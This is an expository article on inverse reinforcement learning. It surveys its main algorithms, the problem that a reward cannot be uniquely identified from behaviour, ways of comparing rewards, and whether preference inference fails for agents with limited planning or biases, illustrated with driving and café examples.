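# How well inverse reinforcement learning recovers human preferences, and whether it fails for bounded agents

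## What inverse reinforcement learning infers and how its success is measured

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state of the world or to each action, and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. IRL instead searches for a reward function that would explain recorded behaviour. Engineers use it when they cannot specify the goal by hand, as with merging politely into traffic. Economists have estimated preferences from sequences of choices in much the same way since the 1980s. Some AI researchers have proposed IRL as a way for machines to learn what people want.

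Most IRL algorithms assume that the demonstrator (the person, animal or program whose behaviour serves as data) plans over the whole future and errs only at random. People have limited time, memory, attention and foresight, so one objection is that IRL fails for bounded agents. Testing this objection requires defining both "bounded" and "fails", and "fails" is harder to define.

### The inverse problem

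The usual framework is the Markov decision process, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use to join the economic and the machine-learning literature. Take a driver on the way to work. The state is the junction the car has reached and the traffic around it, and the actions are the turns on offer. Transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s. The reward r(s, a) might subtract something for every minute and every toll, and a discount factor β, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each turn at each junction. The value V(s) of a state is the total discounted reward the driver can expect from there on, and the value of an action adds its immediate reward to the value of wherever it leads:

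Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states. A driver who plans fully takes the action with the highest Q at every junction. All of the driver's foresight comes from the term V(s′), which is the value of the best continuation of the journey from s′ to its end.

Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), he had in mind computational models of human and animal behaviour, whose rewards are difficult to specify by hand. He also argued that a reward transfers better than a policy. For example, if a road on a driver's route closes, a memorised list of turns becomes useless, but the driver still dislikes delay.

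Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The algorithms take everything in the decision process except the reward, plus either the demonstrator's whole policy or a finite set of trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions). They return a reward under which that behaviour is optimal. Many rewards usually meet this condition, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, so each later method has a rule for choosing among them.

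### Four families of algorithms

Ng and Russell chose the reward that separates the demonstrator's policy from its rivals by the widest margin. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of a state such as minutes or tolls. The value of a policy is then the same weighted sum of its discounted feature totals, called feature counts. A policy that matches the demonstrator's feature counts therefore earns the same reward, whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward, even though it performs close to the expert's level. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), margin methods are highly effective when one reward is clearly better than the alternatives. They are less suited to messy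 data. Rawat and Rust relay the criticism that these methods treat the demonstration as clearly better than any alternative, although real demonstrations are noisy, sometimes suboptimal, and influenced by things the features leave out.

Noisy data call for a behavioural model, an assumption linking rewards to behaviour, that gives every action some probability. The standard choice is the Boltzmann formula, also known as softmax or multinomial logit:

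π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

The sum runs over all the actions a′ available in state s, and σ sets the amount of noise. As σ shrinks towards zero, the demonstrator becomes certain to take the best action, and as σ grows, the actions approach equal probability. For values in between, large mistakes are rarer than small ones. If the motorway's Q exceeds the back road's by 0.85 and σ is 1, the driver takes the motorway on 70% of mornings. A demonstrator who fits this formula is called Boltzmann-rational.

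Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, uses the formula as a likelihood. The analyst specifies a prior distribution over rewards, and the algorithm samples from the posterior, which is the prior updated on the observed behaviour. The result is a distribution over rewards, so it shows how much ambiguity remains. Their version computes Q for a perfect planner who expects no noise in later choices. Rawat and Rust point out that this amounts to treating every departure from the best action as an optimisation error.

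Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008 and revised in 2010, selects the most random policy that reproduces the observed feature counts, because this adds the fewest assumptions to the data. That policy again has the Boltzmann form, but V(s) is now a smoothed maximum, σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ), which allows for randomness in future choices as well. Finding the weights is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the observed actions. The model is also very nearly the same as the one economists call dynamic discrete choice, which John Rust developed in 1987. In Rust's model, people choose optimally but respond to passing tastes that the observer cannot see. Because the choice probabilities are identical, a good fit of the Boltzmann formula is not evidence that people make mistakes.

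Adversarial methods dispense with an explicit model of the environment. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon published in 2016, one neural network learns to tell the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the learner's, while the learner's policy trains to fool it. When training succeeds the discriminating network outputs 0.5 for everything, so it cannot serve as a reward, as Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe. GAIL yields an imitation. Their own method, AIRL, also extracts a reward, by building the discriminator around the expression

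f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + βh(s′) − h(s)

in which g is the reward estimate and h absorbs the value of the position reached. Fu and colleagues prove that g recovers the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends on the state alone, and the analyst restricts g to depend on the state alone. Outside those conditions the separation is only approximate.

### One maximum-entropy update

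A toy example shows how the maximum-entropy algorithm arrives at its weights. A driver can choose a motorway that takes 20 minutes and has one toll, or a back road that takes 30 minutes and is free. Over ten mornings, the driver takes the motorway seven times. With time measured in tens of minutes, the observed feature counts average 2.3 for time and 0.7 for tolls per trip. Both weights start at zero, and σ is 1.

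The algorithm first solves for the policy. With zero weights the routes have equal value, so the model driver picks each half the time. On a real road network this step takes the most computation, because the algorithm has to work back through every future junction. Next it computes the feature counts that this policy would produce, 2.5 for time and 0.5 for tolls, and subtracts them from the observed ones. The real driver spends 0.2 less time and pays 0.2 more tolls than the model driver. Finally, the algorithm multiplies these differences by a step size (here 1) and adds them to the weights, which become −0.2 for time and +0.2 for tolls. Under the new weights the model driver takes the motorway on 60% of mornings, and the algorithm repeats the steps from there.

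The weights stop changing when the model reaches 70% and the counts agree, at about −0.42 for time and +0.42 for tolls. These weights reproduce the driver's frequencies exactly, but they imply that the driver enjoys paying tolls. Any pair in which the toll weight exceeds the time weight by 0.85 fits just as well, including −1.85 for time and −1 for tolls, which describes someone who dislikes both. More mornings on the same two routes would not distinguish these drivers, but adding a third route that trades minutes for tolls at a different rate would.

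### Kinds of boundedness

A bounded agent is one whose limited computation, time, memory, attention or information affects its choices. Four departures from perfect choice are easy to confuse, but they produce different patterns of behaviour.

An agent with limited planning depth considers consequences only a fixed number of steps ahead. In the equation for Q, the value of a short plan replaces V(s′), and later consequences are ignored or roughly estimated. For example, a driver who looks only two junctions ahead takes an empty slip road, missing the queue at the bridge where it ends. Short depth can resemble a low discount factor, but this driver would care a good deal about the queue if they had thought that far ahead, whereas an impatient driver knows about it and cares little.

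An agent with limited attention responds to only part of the state. The driver may plan the whole journey perfectly and still miss the sign announcing today's toll. Some inattention fits the standard model well. Rawat and Rust cite a 2015 result of Matejka and McKay that a person who decides optimally how much information to gather about a set of options, when gathering it takes time or effort, chooses with probabilities of the Boltzmann form. That model covers a single choice, and extending it to sequences of choices requires tracking how the person's beliefs change.

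A person with false beliefs plans with the wrong transition probabilities. A driver who wrongly thinks the back road takes 20 minutes can plan to the end of the journey, attend to everything, and still choose badly. Economists often rule out false beliefs by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. An analyst who already knows the reward can infer the beliefs instead. As an example, Rawat and Rust cite Anderson and colleagues (2025), who set the reward for professional tennis servers at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, then estimated what the servers believed about where to aim.

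Random error means that the agent knows the best action but occasionally does something else, such as drifting into the wrong lane. The Boltzmann formula describes this well if serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. Random errors average out over many observations, but short planning horizons and persistent inattention or false beliefs bias the agent's choices in the same direction whenever the same situation recurs. A model that allows only for random error has to fit this consistent bias by adjusting something else, and the reward is usually the only part that can vary.

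### Four measures of success

The toll-loving driver was a success by one standard and a failure by another, so it matters which standard a given study uses.

Analysts can test a model by how well it predicts held-out behaviour. They fit it to some trajectories, then count how many actions it predicts correctly in the rest, or calculate the probability it gave them. This doesn't require knowing the true reward, so it is the natural measure for field data on people. Arora and Doshi caution that comparing policies state by state can mislead, because two policies may differ in a single state that decides the outcome of the whole task.

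One way to measure success is by task performance, running the learned policy in the environment of the demonstrations and scoring it with the true reward. Arora and Doshi define inverse learning error as the difference in value between the demonstrator's policy and the learned one, both computed with the true reward. The error can be zero even when the two policies differ, if both are optimal. Because this measure requires knowing the true reward, it applies mainly to tests in which the experimenter set it.

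Reward recovery succeeds if the inferred reward equals the true one, apart from differences that do not matter for the intended use. Subtracting the values of one reward from the other is a poor test of this, because multiplying every reward by ten changes the values but not the optimal policy, while two rewards that agree almost everywhere can produce quite different behaviour.

One measure of success is low regret after transfer to a new environment. The analyst finds the policy that is best there under the inferred reward. Regret is how much less true reward this policy earns than the policy that is best under the true reward.

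A method can score well on prediction and task performance but badly on reward recovery and transfer. Suppose the driver actually dislikes both time and tolls, with weights of −1.85 and −1. At the old toll, a route planner that optimises the inferred reward correctly picks the motorway. If the toll then triples, the inferred reward predicts that the driver will take the motorway on 84% of mornings, but the driver takes it on only 24%. The planner still picks the motorway every time, which leaves the driver worse off by 1.15 times the old toll on each trip.

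That example relies on having only two routes, but the gap remains even when the policy is fully known. Rawat and Rust show that anyone can get a perfect fit by setting the reward of each action to log π(a | s), the logarithm of the probability with which the demonstrator takes it. This reward equals the true one plus the discounted value the demonstrator expected in the next state, minus the value of the present state. It therefore includes the value of where the action led in the old environment. That value stays in the reward after the road layout changes, so the optimiser still favours a turn that used to lead somewhere good. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, start from the same difficulty. Rewards that explain the same behaviour may induce different policies in a new setting, so the analyst needs another criterion for choosing which policy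 to deploy.

Fu and colleagues measured the gap with a simulated four-legged "ant" that learns to run. Their demonstrator was a program trained on the true reward, and they gave each algorithm 50 demonstrations. In the original environment, the demonstrator scored 1537.9 on average, GAIL 1358.7 and AIRL 1238.6, while random actions scored −108.1. They then disabled and shrank two of the ant's front legs. The policy that GAIL had learned scored −58.8 and did not move forward. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130.3 and crawled with the hind legs, while one trained on the true reward scored 315.5. The demonstrator was not bounded in the sense above, because it had trained directly on the true reward, so failed transfer alone is not evidence that a demonstrator's limits are to blame.

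### Comparing two rewards

A fair comparison has to ignore the harmless differences. Besides scale and added constants, these include potential shaping, in which the agent receives a bonus for reaching a state and pays it back on leaving, so that the best policy does not change. Gleave and colleagues designed the EPIC distance for this purpose in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It first converts each reward to a canonical form: it adds the discounted average reward on offer from the next state and subtracts the average on offer from the present one, with a constant correction, and any shaping cancels. Then it computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, and turns it into a distance:

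D = √(1 − ρ) / √2

The EPIC distance between two reward functions is 0 if they differ only in ways that never change the optimal policy, and 1 if they are exact opposites. It can be computed without training a policy. Gleave and colleagues prove that EPIC bounds the regret of optimal policies. In their experiments, the distance from a learned reward to the true one predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward performed, even in unseen environments.

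Later work has found limits to EPIC. Its canonical form averages over transitions that may never have occurred in training, where a learned reward can take almost any value. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) identifies this as a source of inaccurate comparisons. *STARC* (2023) proves that no metric of EPIC's type guarantees that a small distance means small regret, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. When a study can compute regret directly in the environment where the reward will be used, its regret figure deserves more weight than its EPIC figure. A distance is more useful when that environment is not yet known.

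### What "IRL fails for bounded agents" can mean

On the *prediction reading*, the claim is that IRL predicts the behaviour of bounded agents badly. Held-out behaviour tests this directly, and the claim could well be false even if every other criticism of IRL is true. Behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict actions from states, may forecast a short-sighted driver's turns well without inferring a reward.

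On the *wrong-reward reading*, the algorithm attributes behaviour to a preference when a limit on the demonstrator's foresight caused it. For example, the driver joins the queue at the bridge every morning without having foreseen it. Because the algorithm's behavioural model assumes foresight, the inferred reward favours bridges, or at least does not penalise queues. The error comes from misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed behavioural model and the demonstrator's actual behaviour, so a better model might correct it. Testing this reading requires a known true reward and a measure such as EPIC to compare it with the inferred one.

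On the *impossibility reading*, no behavioural data could reveal the right reward, so a better model would not help. For example, a short-sighted driver who hates queues and a far-sighted one who likes the bridge may make the same turns at every junction anyone could observe. The impossibility reading is a mathematical claim about the data. A proof can establish it, as can an example of two different drivers who behave identically in every available environment, but an algorithm's poor score cannot. A single environment in which the two drivers would behave differently refutes the claim for that pair.

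The *bad-results reading* is that optimising the inferred reward leads to outcomes that are poor by the demonstrator's true reward. Regret measures how poor they are, and it depends on the environment as well as on the inference. A wrong reward can be harmless in the environment where the demonstrations took place, as with the toll-loving driver before the toll went up. Even a small error can lead to high regret in an environment where the optimiser can exploit it.

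All four readings also need a baseline, because the reward is not identifiable even from perfect information about optimal behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit Russell with observing this in 1998. To attribute a wrong reward or high regret to a demonstrator's bounds, an experiment has to show that a fully planning demonstrator with the same reward and the same amount of data would have given a better result.

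## Mathematical results for demonstrators who plan fully

Suppose an unbounded driver plans the whole journey and chooses exactly as the Boltzmann formula predicts. An analyst who has watched long enough to know the probability of every turn at every junction still cannot work out the driver's reward, even if they also know the road network, the discount factor β and the noise level σ.

### Potential shaping

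Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where E averages over the states that action a can lead to. Ng, Harada and Russell described this transformation, potential shaping, in 1999. To see its effect on behaviour, guess that the new value of each state is V(s) − h(s), and put that into the equation for Q:

Q_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[h(s′)] − h(s) + β E[V(s′) − h(s′)] = Q(s, a) − h(s)

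The terms in h(s′) cancel, so the value of every action in state s falls by h(s). The smoothed maximum V(s) therefore also falls by h(s), which confirms the guess. The Boltzmann formula depends only on the differences between action values, which have not changed, so the policy is the same.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that for every choice of value function, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions, for example, has 100 unknown rewards, one for each pair of state and action. The five action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so only four are independent, and the policy provides only 80 independent numbers. That leaves 20 numbers free, one for each state, no matter how much behavior the analyst observes.

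A demonstrator who never errs reveals even less, because the analyst learns only which action is best in each state. A reward of 1 for that action and 0 for all others explains the behaviour perfectly. Errors help because how often the demonstrator chooses a worse action shows how much worse it is, but this holds only if the errors follow the Boltzmann form.

### The log-policy reward

The log-policy reward, log π(a | s), is potential shaping with h = V, as the logarithm of the Boltzmann formula shows:

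σ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = r(s, a) + β E[V(s′)] − V(s)

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that a reward equal to σ times the log probability of each action fits the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the smoothed maximum under this reward is σ log 1 = 0 everywhere. Every state is then equally good, and planning ahead makes no difference. A driver who simply liked making certain turns would therefore behave exactly like one who had planned the whole route, an example of a wider ambiguity between how people plan and what they want. The paper also notes that a reward of this kind exists for any policy that gives every action a positive probability, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the demonstrator plans fully.

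Equivalent rewards stop being equivalent when the roads change. Suppose a driver can turn left at a junction towards a bridge or right towards a ring road. Either turn takes 10 minutes, and the rest of the trip takes 10 minutes over the bridge or 20 on the ring road. If the reward is minus the travel time in tens of minutes, with no discounting and σ = 1, turning left is worth −2 and turning right −3, so the driver turns left on 73% of mornings. The log-policy reward also predicts 73%. It is −0.31 for left, −1.31 for right, and 0 for the rest of the trip, where the driver has no choices to make.

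A diversion now sends cars that turn left to the ring road and cars that turn right to the bridge. A driver who knows about it turns left on only 27% of mornings. The log-policy reward is still 1 higher for turning left, so the predicted share of left turns stays at 73%. A route planner that optimised this reward would turn left every day and arrive ten minutes late.

If the roads and the discount factor stay the same, the log-policy reward is good enough for comparing policies. Shaping subtracts the same h(s) from the value of every policy that starts in s, so h(s) cancels when the analyst compares two of them. Some predictions about changed environments are also the same for every reward that fits the observed behavior. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021), who study which predictions these are and urge caution because others depend heavily on the reward the analyst picks.

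### Anchor actions

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming that they already know the reward of one action in every state. Rawat and Rust trace this approach to Hotz and Miller (1993) and to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), among others. An anchor action in each of 20 states supplies exactly the 20 missing numbers. For the anchor a₀, the Boltzmann formula becomes

V(s) = r(s, a₀) + β E[V(s′)] − σ log π(a₀ | s)

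Each state gives one such linear equation, and together these equations determine V. The analyst then computes Q(s, a) = V(s) + σ log π(a | s) for each remaining action and subtracts β E[V(s′)] to get that action's reward.

At the junction, suppose the analyst knows that the reward is −1 for a right turn, −1 for the bridge and −2 for the ring road. Turning right, which leads to the ring road, is then worth −3 in total. The driver's frequencies make turning left worth 1 more, or −2. Subtracting the bridge's −1 leaves −1 for the left turn itself, which is correct. If the analyst wrongly assumes that the ring road's reward is −1, the same steps give the left turn a reward of 0. The model still fits the original behaviour perfectly, so the analyst could not detect the mistake from the original data, but after the diversion it predicts 73% left turns instead of 27%.

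Credible anchors exist in some settings. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people reading serialised fiction, who can stop at any time. The study sets the reward for stopping at zero and treats stopping as final. This is plausible, but it would be wrong if readers found stopping at a cliffhanger more unpleasant than stopping elsewhere. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that a known average reward across actions works as well as a known reward for one action. In medicine, for example, records of how patients fared under past treatment could supply that average.

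### Several environments or discount factors

Watching the same driver before and after the diversion removes the need for an anchor. Before the diversion, left's advantage of 1 equals the left turn's reward minus the right turn's, plus the bridge's advantage over the ring road. Afterwards, left's advantage of −1 equals the same difference in turn rewards minus the bridge's advantage. Adding the two equations shows that the turns have equal rewards, so the bridge must be better than the ring road by 1. The log-policy reward satisfies the first equation but not the second.

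Cao and colleagues prove the general result that behaviour in two environments determines the reward up to an added constant if the environments differ enough. This condition means that no shaping term in one environment is also a shaping term in the other, apart from constants. In each environment, the reward can be written in terms of that environment's unknown value function. Setting the two expressions equal gives one equation for each state and action, so 20 states and 5 actions give 100 equations for 40 unknowns. Because the equations outnumber the unknowns, there may be no solution. In that case, no single reward explains the behaviour in both environments under the assumed model, a conclusion that behaviour in one environment can never support.

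The same theorem covers two demonstrators who share a reward and an environment but have different discount factors. A more patient driver gives more weight to where a turn leads but the same weight to the turn itself, so comparing the two drivers separates the reward for the turn from the value of where it leads. Rawat and Rust also cite Yao and colleagues (2024), who show that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies both the rewards and the discount factors. Differences in how people plan can therefore help an analyst infer their rewards, provided the analyst models those differences correctly.

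A deadline can have a similar effect within a single environment. Cao and colleagues show that the way choices shift as time runs out can be enough to identify the reward, if the reward does not change over time and the analyst knows the payoff at the end. The actions also have to be varied enough, and the analyst needs to see many complete runs.

These results require a driver observed in two environments to want the same things in both and to know how the new roads work. Two drivers with different patience must have identical preferences. The results also assume that the analyst knows each policy exactly. Cao and colleagues warn that if the two environments differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated frequencies can become large errors in the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,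 extend the theory to a finite number of demonstrations. They guarantee that the recovered reward transfers to any new transition probabilities when two experts have acted under sufficiently different ones. With a single expert, the guarantee covers only small changes to the environment.

### AIRL's recovery theorem

AIRL needs only one environment because it assumes that the reward depends on the state alone. The theorem of Fu and colleagues also requires that the environment is deterministic and that a chain of links joins every state to every other. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step.

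The proof follows from the shaping formula. If two rewards r and r′ produce the same policy, then r′(s) − r(s) = β E[h(s′)] − h(s) for some h. Since neither reward depends on the action, E[h(s′)] must be the same for every action in s. In a deterministic environment, h is therefore equal at all the states one step from s. The links then make h equal everywhere, so r′ differs from r only by a constant. At the junction, requiring that the reward not depend on the action rules out the log-policy reward, which rewards the driver for turning left rather than for being on the bridge.

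Cao and colleagues later pointed out that linked states are not sufficient when transitions are random. In the extreme case, the demonstrator has only one action, so watching them reveals no preferences even if all the states are linked. They proved that the linking condition is sufficient if the number of actions with independent transition probabilities in each state equals the number of possible next states. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also finds cases that meet the linking condition and still fail. It proposes a condition on the rank of the transition matrix instead, but acknowledges that this condition cannot be checked when the dynamics are unknown, which is the situation AIRL was designed for. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same rank condition for discount factors approaching 1.

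Rawat and Rust say that economic applications rarely satisfy these conditions, because people's gains and losses depend on their actions. A driver pays a toll for choosing a road, and a shopper pays a price for buying. Traffic is also not deterministic. If the reward depends on the action, changes in AIRL's value term h can offset changes in its reward term g, which makes the reward ambiguous again. Analysts can at least test the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. In the example with 20 states, such a reward has to satisfy far more equations than it has unknowns, so many observed policies will rule it out.

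### Choosing environments actively

If varied environments resolve the ambiguity, an analyst who can choose the environments should pick the most informative ones. Road conditions in a driving simulator are easy to change, but every demonstration takes up a driver's time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that repeatedly picks one environment from a finite set and then receives demonstrations there. The aim is to keep regret low even in the environment where it is highest.

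The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the expert plans fully and is Boltzmann-rational, and that the learner knows the noise level. It first visits the environments in rotation. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it calculates how strongly the best policy in each environment depends on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, and picks the environment where this dependence is strongest. An environment provides no information about its own shaping terms, because they do not affect the policy there.

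After the rotation phase, the bound on worst-case regret shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the total number of demonstrations. The bound depends on how many independent components of the reward the environments can reveal, not on the number of environments. In an environment outside the set, regret has an additional term for components that none of the available environments reveals, and more demonstrations from the same set cannot reduce it.

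Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner received 100 demonstrations from simulated experts that followed the optimal noisy policy, and was then tested on 1,000 new environments. The ten training environments differed from one another to a similar degree in one test and unevenly in the other. The comparison included an earlier method by Buening and colleagues, which searches for environments where the current reward estimate is likely to do badly.

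| Method | Worst regret × 100, evenly different training environments | Worst regret × 100, unevenly different training environments |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without rotation phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after rotation phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Buening and colleagues' method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Rotation throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
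| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

When the environments differed evenly, using several of them gave nearly all of the benefit, and actively choosing among them added little. When they differed unevenly, active choice without rotation reduced the worst regret by about a third compared with rotation throughout. In both tests, IRL from a single environment did worse than behaviour cloning even though the demonstrators planned perfectly, so single-environment IRL is a poor baseline for judging how much harm bounded planning does.

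The second experiment used sets of 100 small mazes with three goals of different value. Active choice without the rotation phase needed 20 demonstrations to match what rotation achieved with 100. It often picked unsolvable mazes. An expert who cannot reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that the ordinary squares are all worth the same. The version without rotation did best in these tests, but the guarantee covers only the version with it. The required length of the rotation phase also depends on the unknown reward, so Villin and colleagues set it to a third of the budget.

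The guarantee also covers experts who do not fit the assumed model, but with an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the optimum. A driver who looks only two junctions ahead would fall slightly short on roads where the turn that looks best is the best, and far short where an empty slip road ends in a queue.

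## Mathematical results for limited and biased demonstrators

Suppose a person stands one step from a café and, in the other direction, three steps from a restaurant. The café is worth 4 to them and the restaurant 10. Each step subtracts 1 from the total, and arriving at either place ends the episode. A person who plans fully compares 4 − 1 = 3 with 10 − 3 = 7 and goes to the restaurant. A person who looks only two steps ahead counts two steps of walking towards the restaurant but not the meal at the end, so they compare 3 with −2 and go to the café.

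An observer watches the two-step planner and compares the true reward with one that has the two values swapped. The observer assumes full planning and a Boltzmann choice between the two destinations, with σ = 1. Under these assumptions, the true reward would lead to the café on 1.8% of trips. The swapped reward gives the café a value of 9 and the restaurant a value of 1, so it would lead to the café almost every time. One visit to the café therefore favours the swapped reward by about 56 to 1, and three visits favour it by about 170,000 to 1. More data from the same street makes the observer more confident of the wrong answer. A machine that acted on that answer would take the person to the café every time, at a loss of 4 per trip.

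An observer who knows that the person looks two steps ahead expects the person to choose the café on at least 99% of trips under either reward. Café visits are therefore almost uninformative, with odds of 1.007 to 1, but they do not mislead the observer. If the restaurant is moved to two steps away, the person compares 3 with 8 and goes there. A single restaurant visit then favours the true reward by about 1,090 to 1.

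Moving the restaurant one step closer also reveals the planning limit. For a full planner, the move changes the comparison by exactly 1, whatever the two places are worth. For the two-step planner, it changes the comparison by 10, from 5 in favour of the café to 5 in favour of the restaurant, and no full planner with σ = 1 would switch so sharply. If σ is unknown, the analyst needs a third layout, because a full planner with σ = 0.1 who values the café at 4 and the restaurant at 5.5 behaves exactly like the two-step planner in the first two. When the café is two steps away and the restaurant three, this full planner goes to the restaurant and the two-step planner goes to the café. The example is consistent with the wrong-reward reading, and it refutes the impossibility reading for these people.

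### Any reward can explain any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study an analyst who, unlike the better-informed observer, does not know how the person plans. They describe a person as a pair of a reward R and a planner p, which turns rewards into policies. The analyst knows the person's policy π in every state and looks for pairs with p(R) = π.

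Every reward belongs to such a pair. Take any R at all, and combine it with a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. Behaviour alone therefore excludes no reward. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three degenerate pairs that fit any policy:

- An indifferent planner with a reward of zero everywhere. This person wants nothing and goes to the café anyway.
- A greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.
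- An anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. This person hates every step they take.

The last of these is an example of a general trick. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that flips the sign of the reward and then applies p. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel. So for every account of what a person wants, there is another that fits their behaviour equally well, in which they want the opposite and consistently act against it.

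Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the degenerate pairs. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair. Given any pair (p, R) that fits, a program can produce π by applying p to R. This adds one short instruction, so π is hardly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Given π, a few more lines produce each degenerate pair. For example, the greedy planner is a loop that finds a maximum, and its reward only checks whether an action is the one π selects. The complexity of each degenerate pair is therefore within a constant of the minimum for any pair that fits. Changing two signs also adds little to the program's length, so the true pair and its opposite are about equally complex.

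The constant depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is a single character, so the theorem covers only languages that can express these basic operations briefly. The paper leaves it to intuition how short those expressions must be. In the referees' reports on the submitted draft, published by NIPS (2018), one referee objected that a large constant would admit an enormous number of pairs to the "simplest" group. Another complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without an experiment on people.

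Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the planner-reward pair a sensible person would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones, so that preferring simpler pairs would lead to a wrong answer. Their evidence is that a realistic planner has to specify the size of every bias. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, and the planner would have to encode why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and people's judgements of their own values can shift with the order of the questions. This evidence is suggestive, but even if the conjecture is false, the sign-flip result still holds, so simplicity cannot distinguish a reward from its negative.

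Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. Whatever policy a machine follows, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. If the demonstrator's behaviour rules out no reward, it cannot rule out that one, so the machine's regret could be that high.

Moving the restaurant does not rule out the degenerate pairs. The analyst can treat the layout as part of the state, so that π covers every layout, and the pairs still reproduce π. Moving the restaurant worked in the café example because both observers had already assumed a particular form of planner.

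This is the strongest form of the impossibility reading, but it is not specific to bounded agents. If a perfect planner always walks to the restaurant, that behaviour also fits a planner with no preferences. An analyst can avoid the theorem's conclusion by assuming either full planning or a two-step limit, but neither assumption comes from the behaviour.

### How much the analyst has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions about planners and rewards will let an analyst infer the rest from enough data. People routinely judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and these judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must share some assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

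The café example shows how modest these assumptions can be. If the person values places rather than individual movements, the greedy pair is ruled out, because its reward is attached to steps. If they choose what looks better to them more often than what looks worse, the anti-greedy pair is ruled out too. If their preferences have some effect on what they do, so is the indifferent planner. The remaining unknowns are the planning depth, the noise and the values of two places, which a few changes of layout can determine. None of these assumptions is certain, since some people, for example, walk because they enjoy walking.

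Information about how a person reaches a decision can also help identify their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that he is probably bluffing. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. These opposite rewards lead to the same call. An analyst who could see her reasoning could tell them apart, because she calculates odds in the first case and reads Bob's face in the second. If Alice is human, though, the analyst would first have to know what the signals in her brain represent.

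Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has described a related puzzle called the "easy goal inference problem". An analyst has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every situation, and must find any reasonable account of what that person wants. The problem is easy only compared with the real task, where data are scarce, and Christiano argued that even this version is unsolved. To build a machine that does better than copy the person, the analyst needs a model of the person's mistakes, but the table does not show which actions are mistakes.

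### Good predictions from wrong preferences

Analysts usually choose between models by how well they predict behaviour. In a post on misspecification, the machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans explain why better prediction does not show that the preferences in the model are correct. They credit Christiano with similar points.

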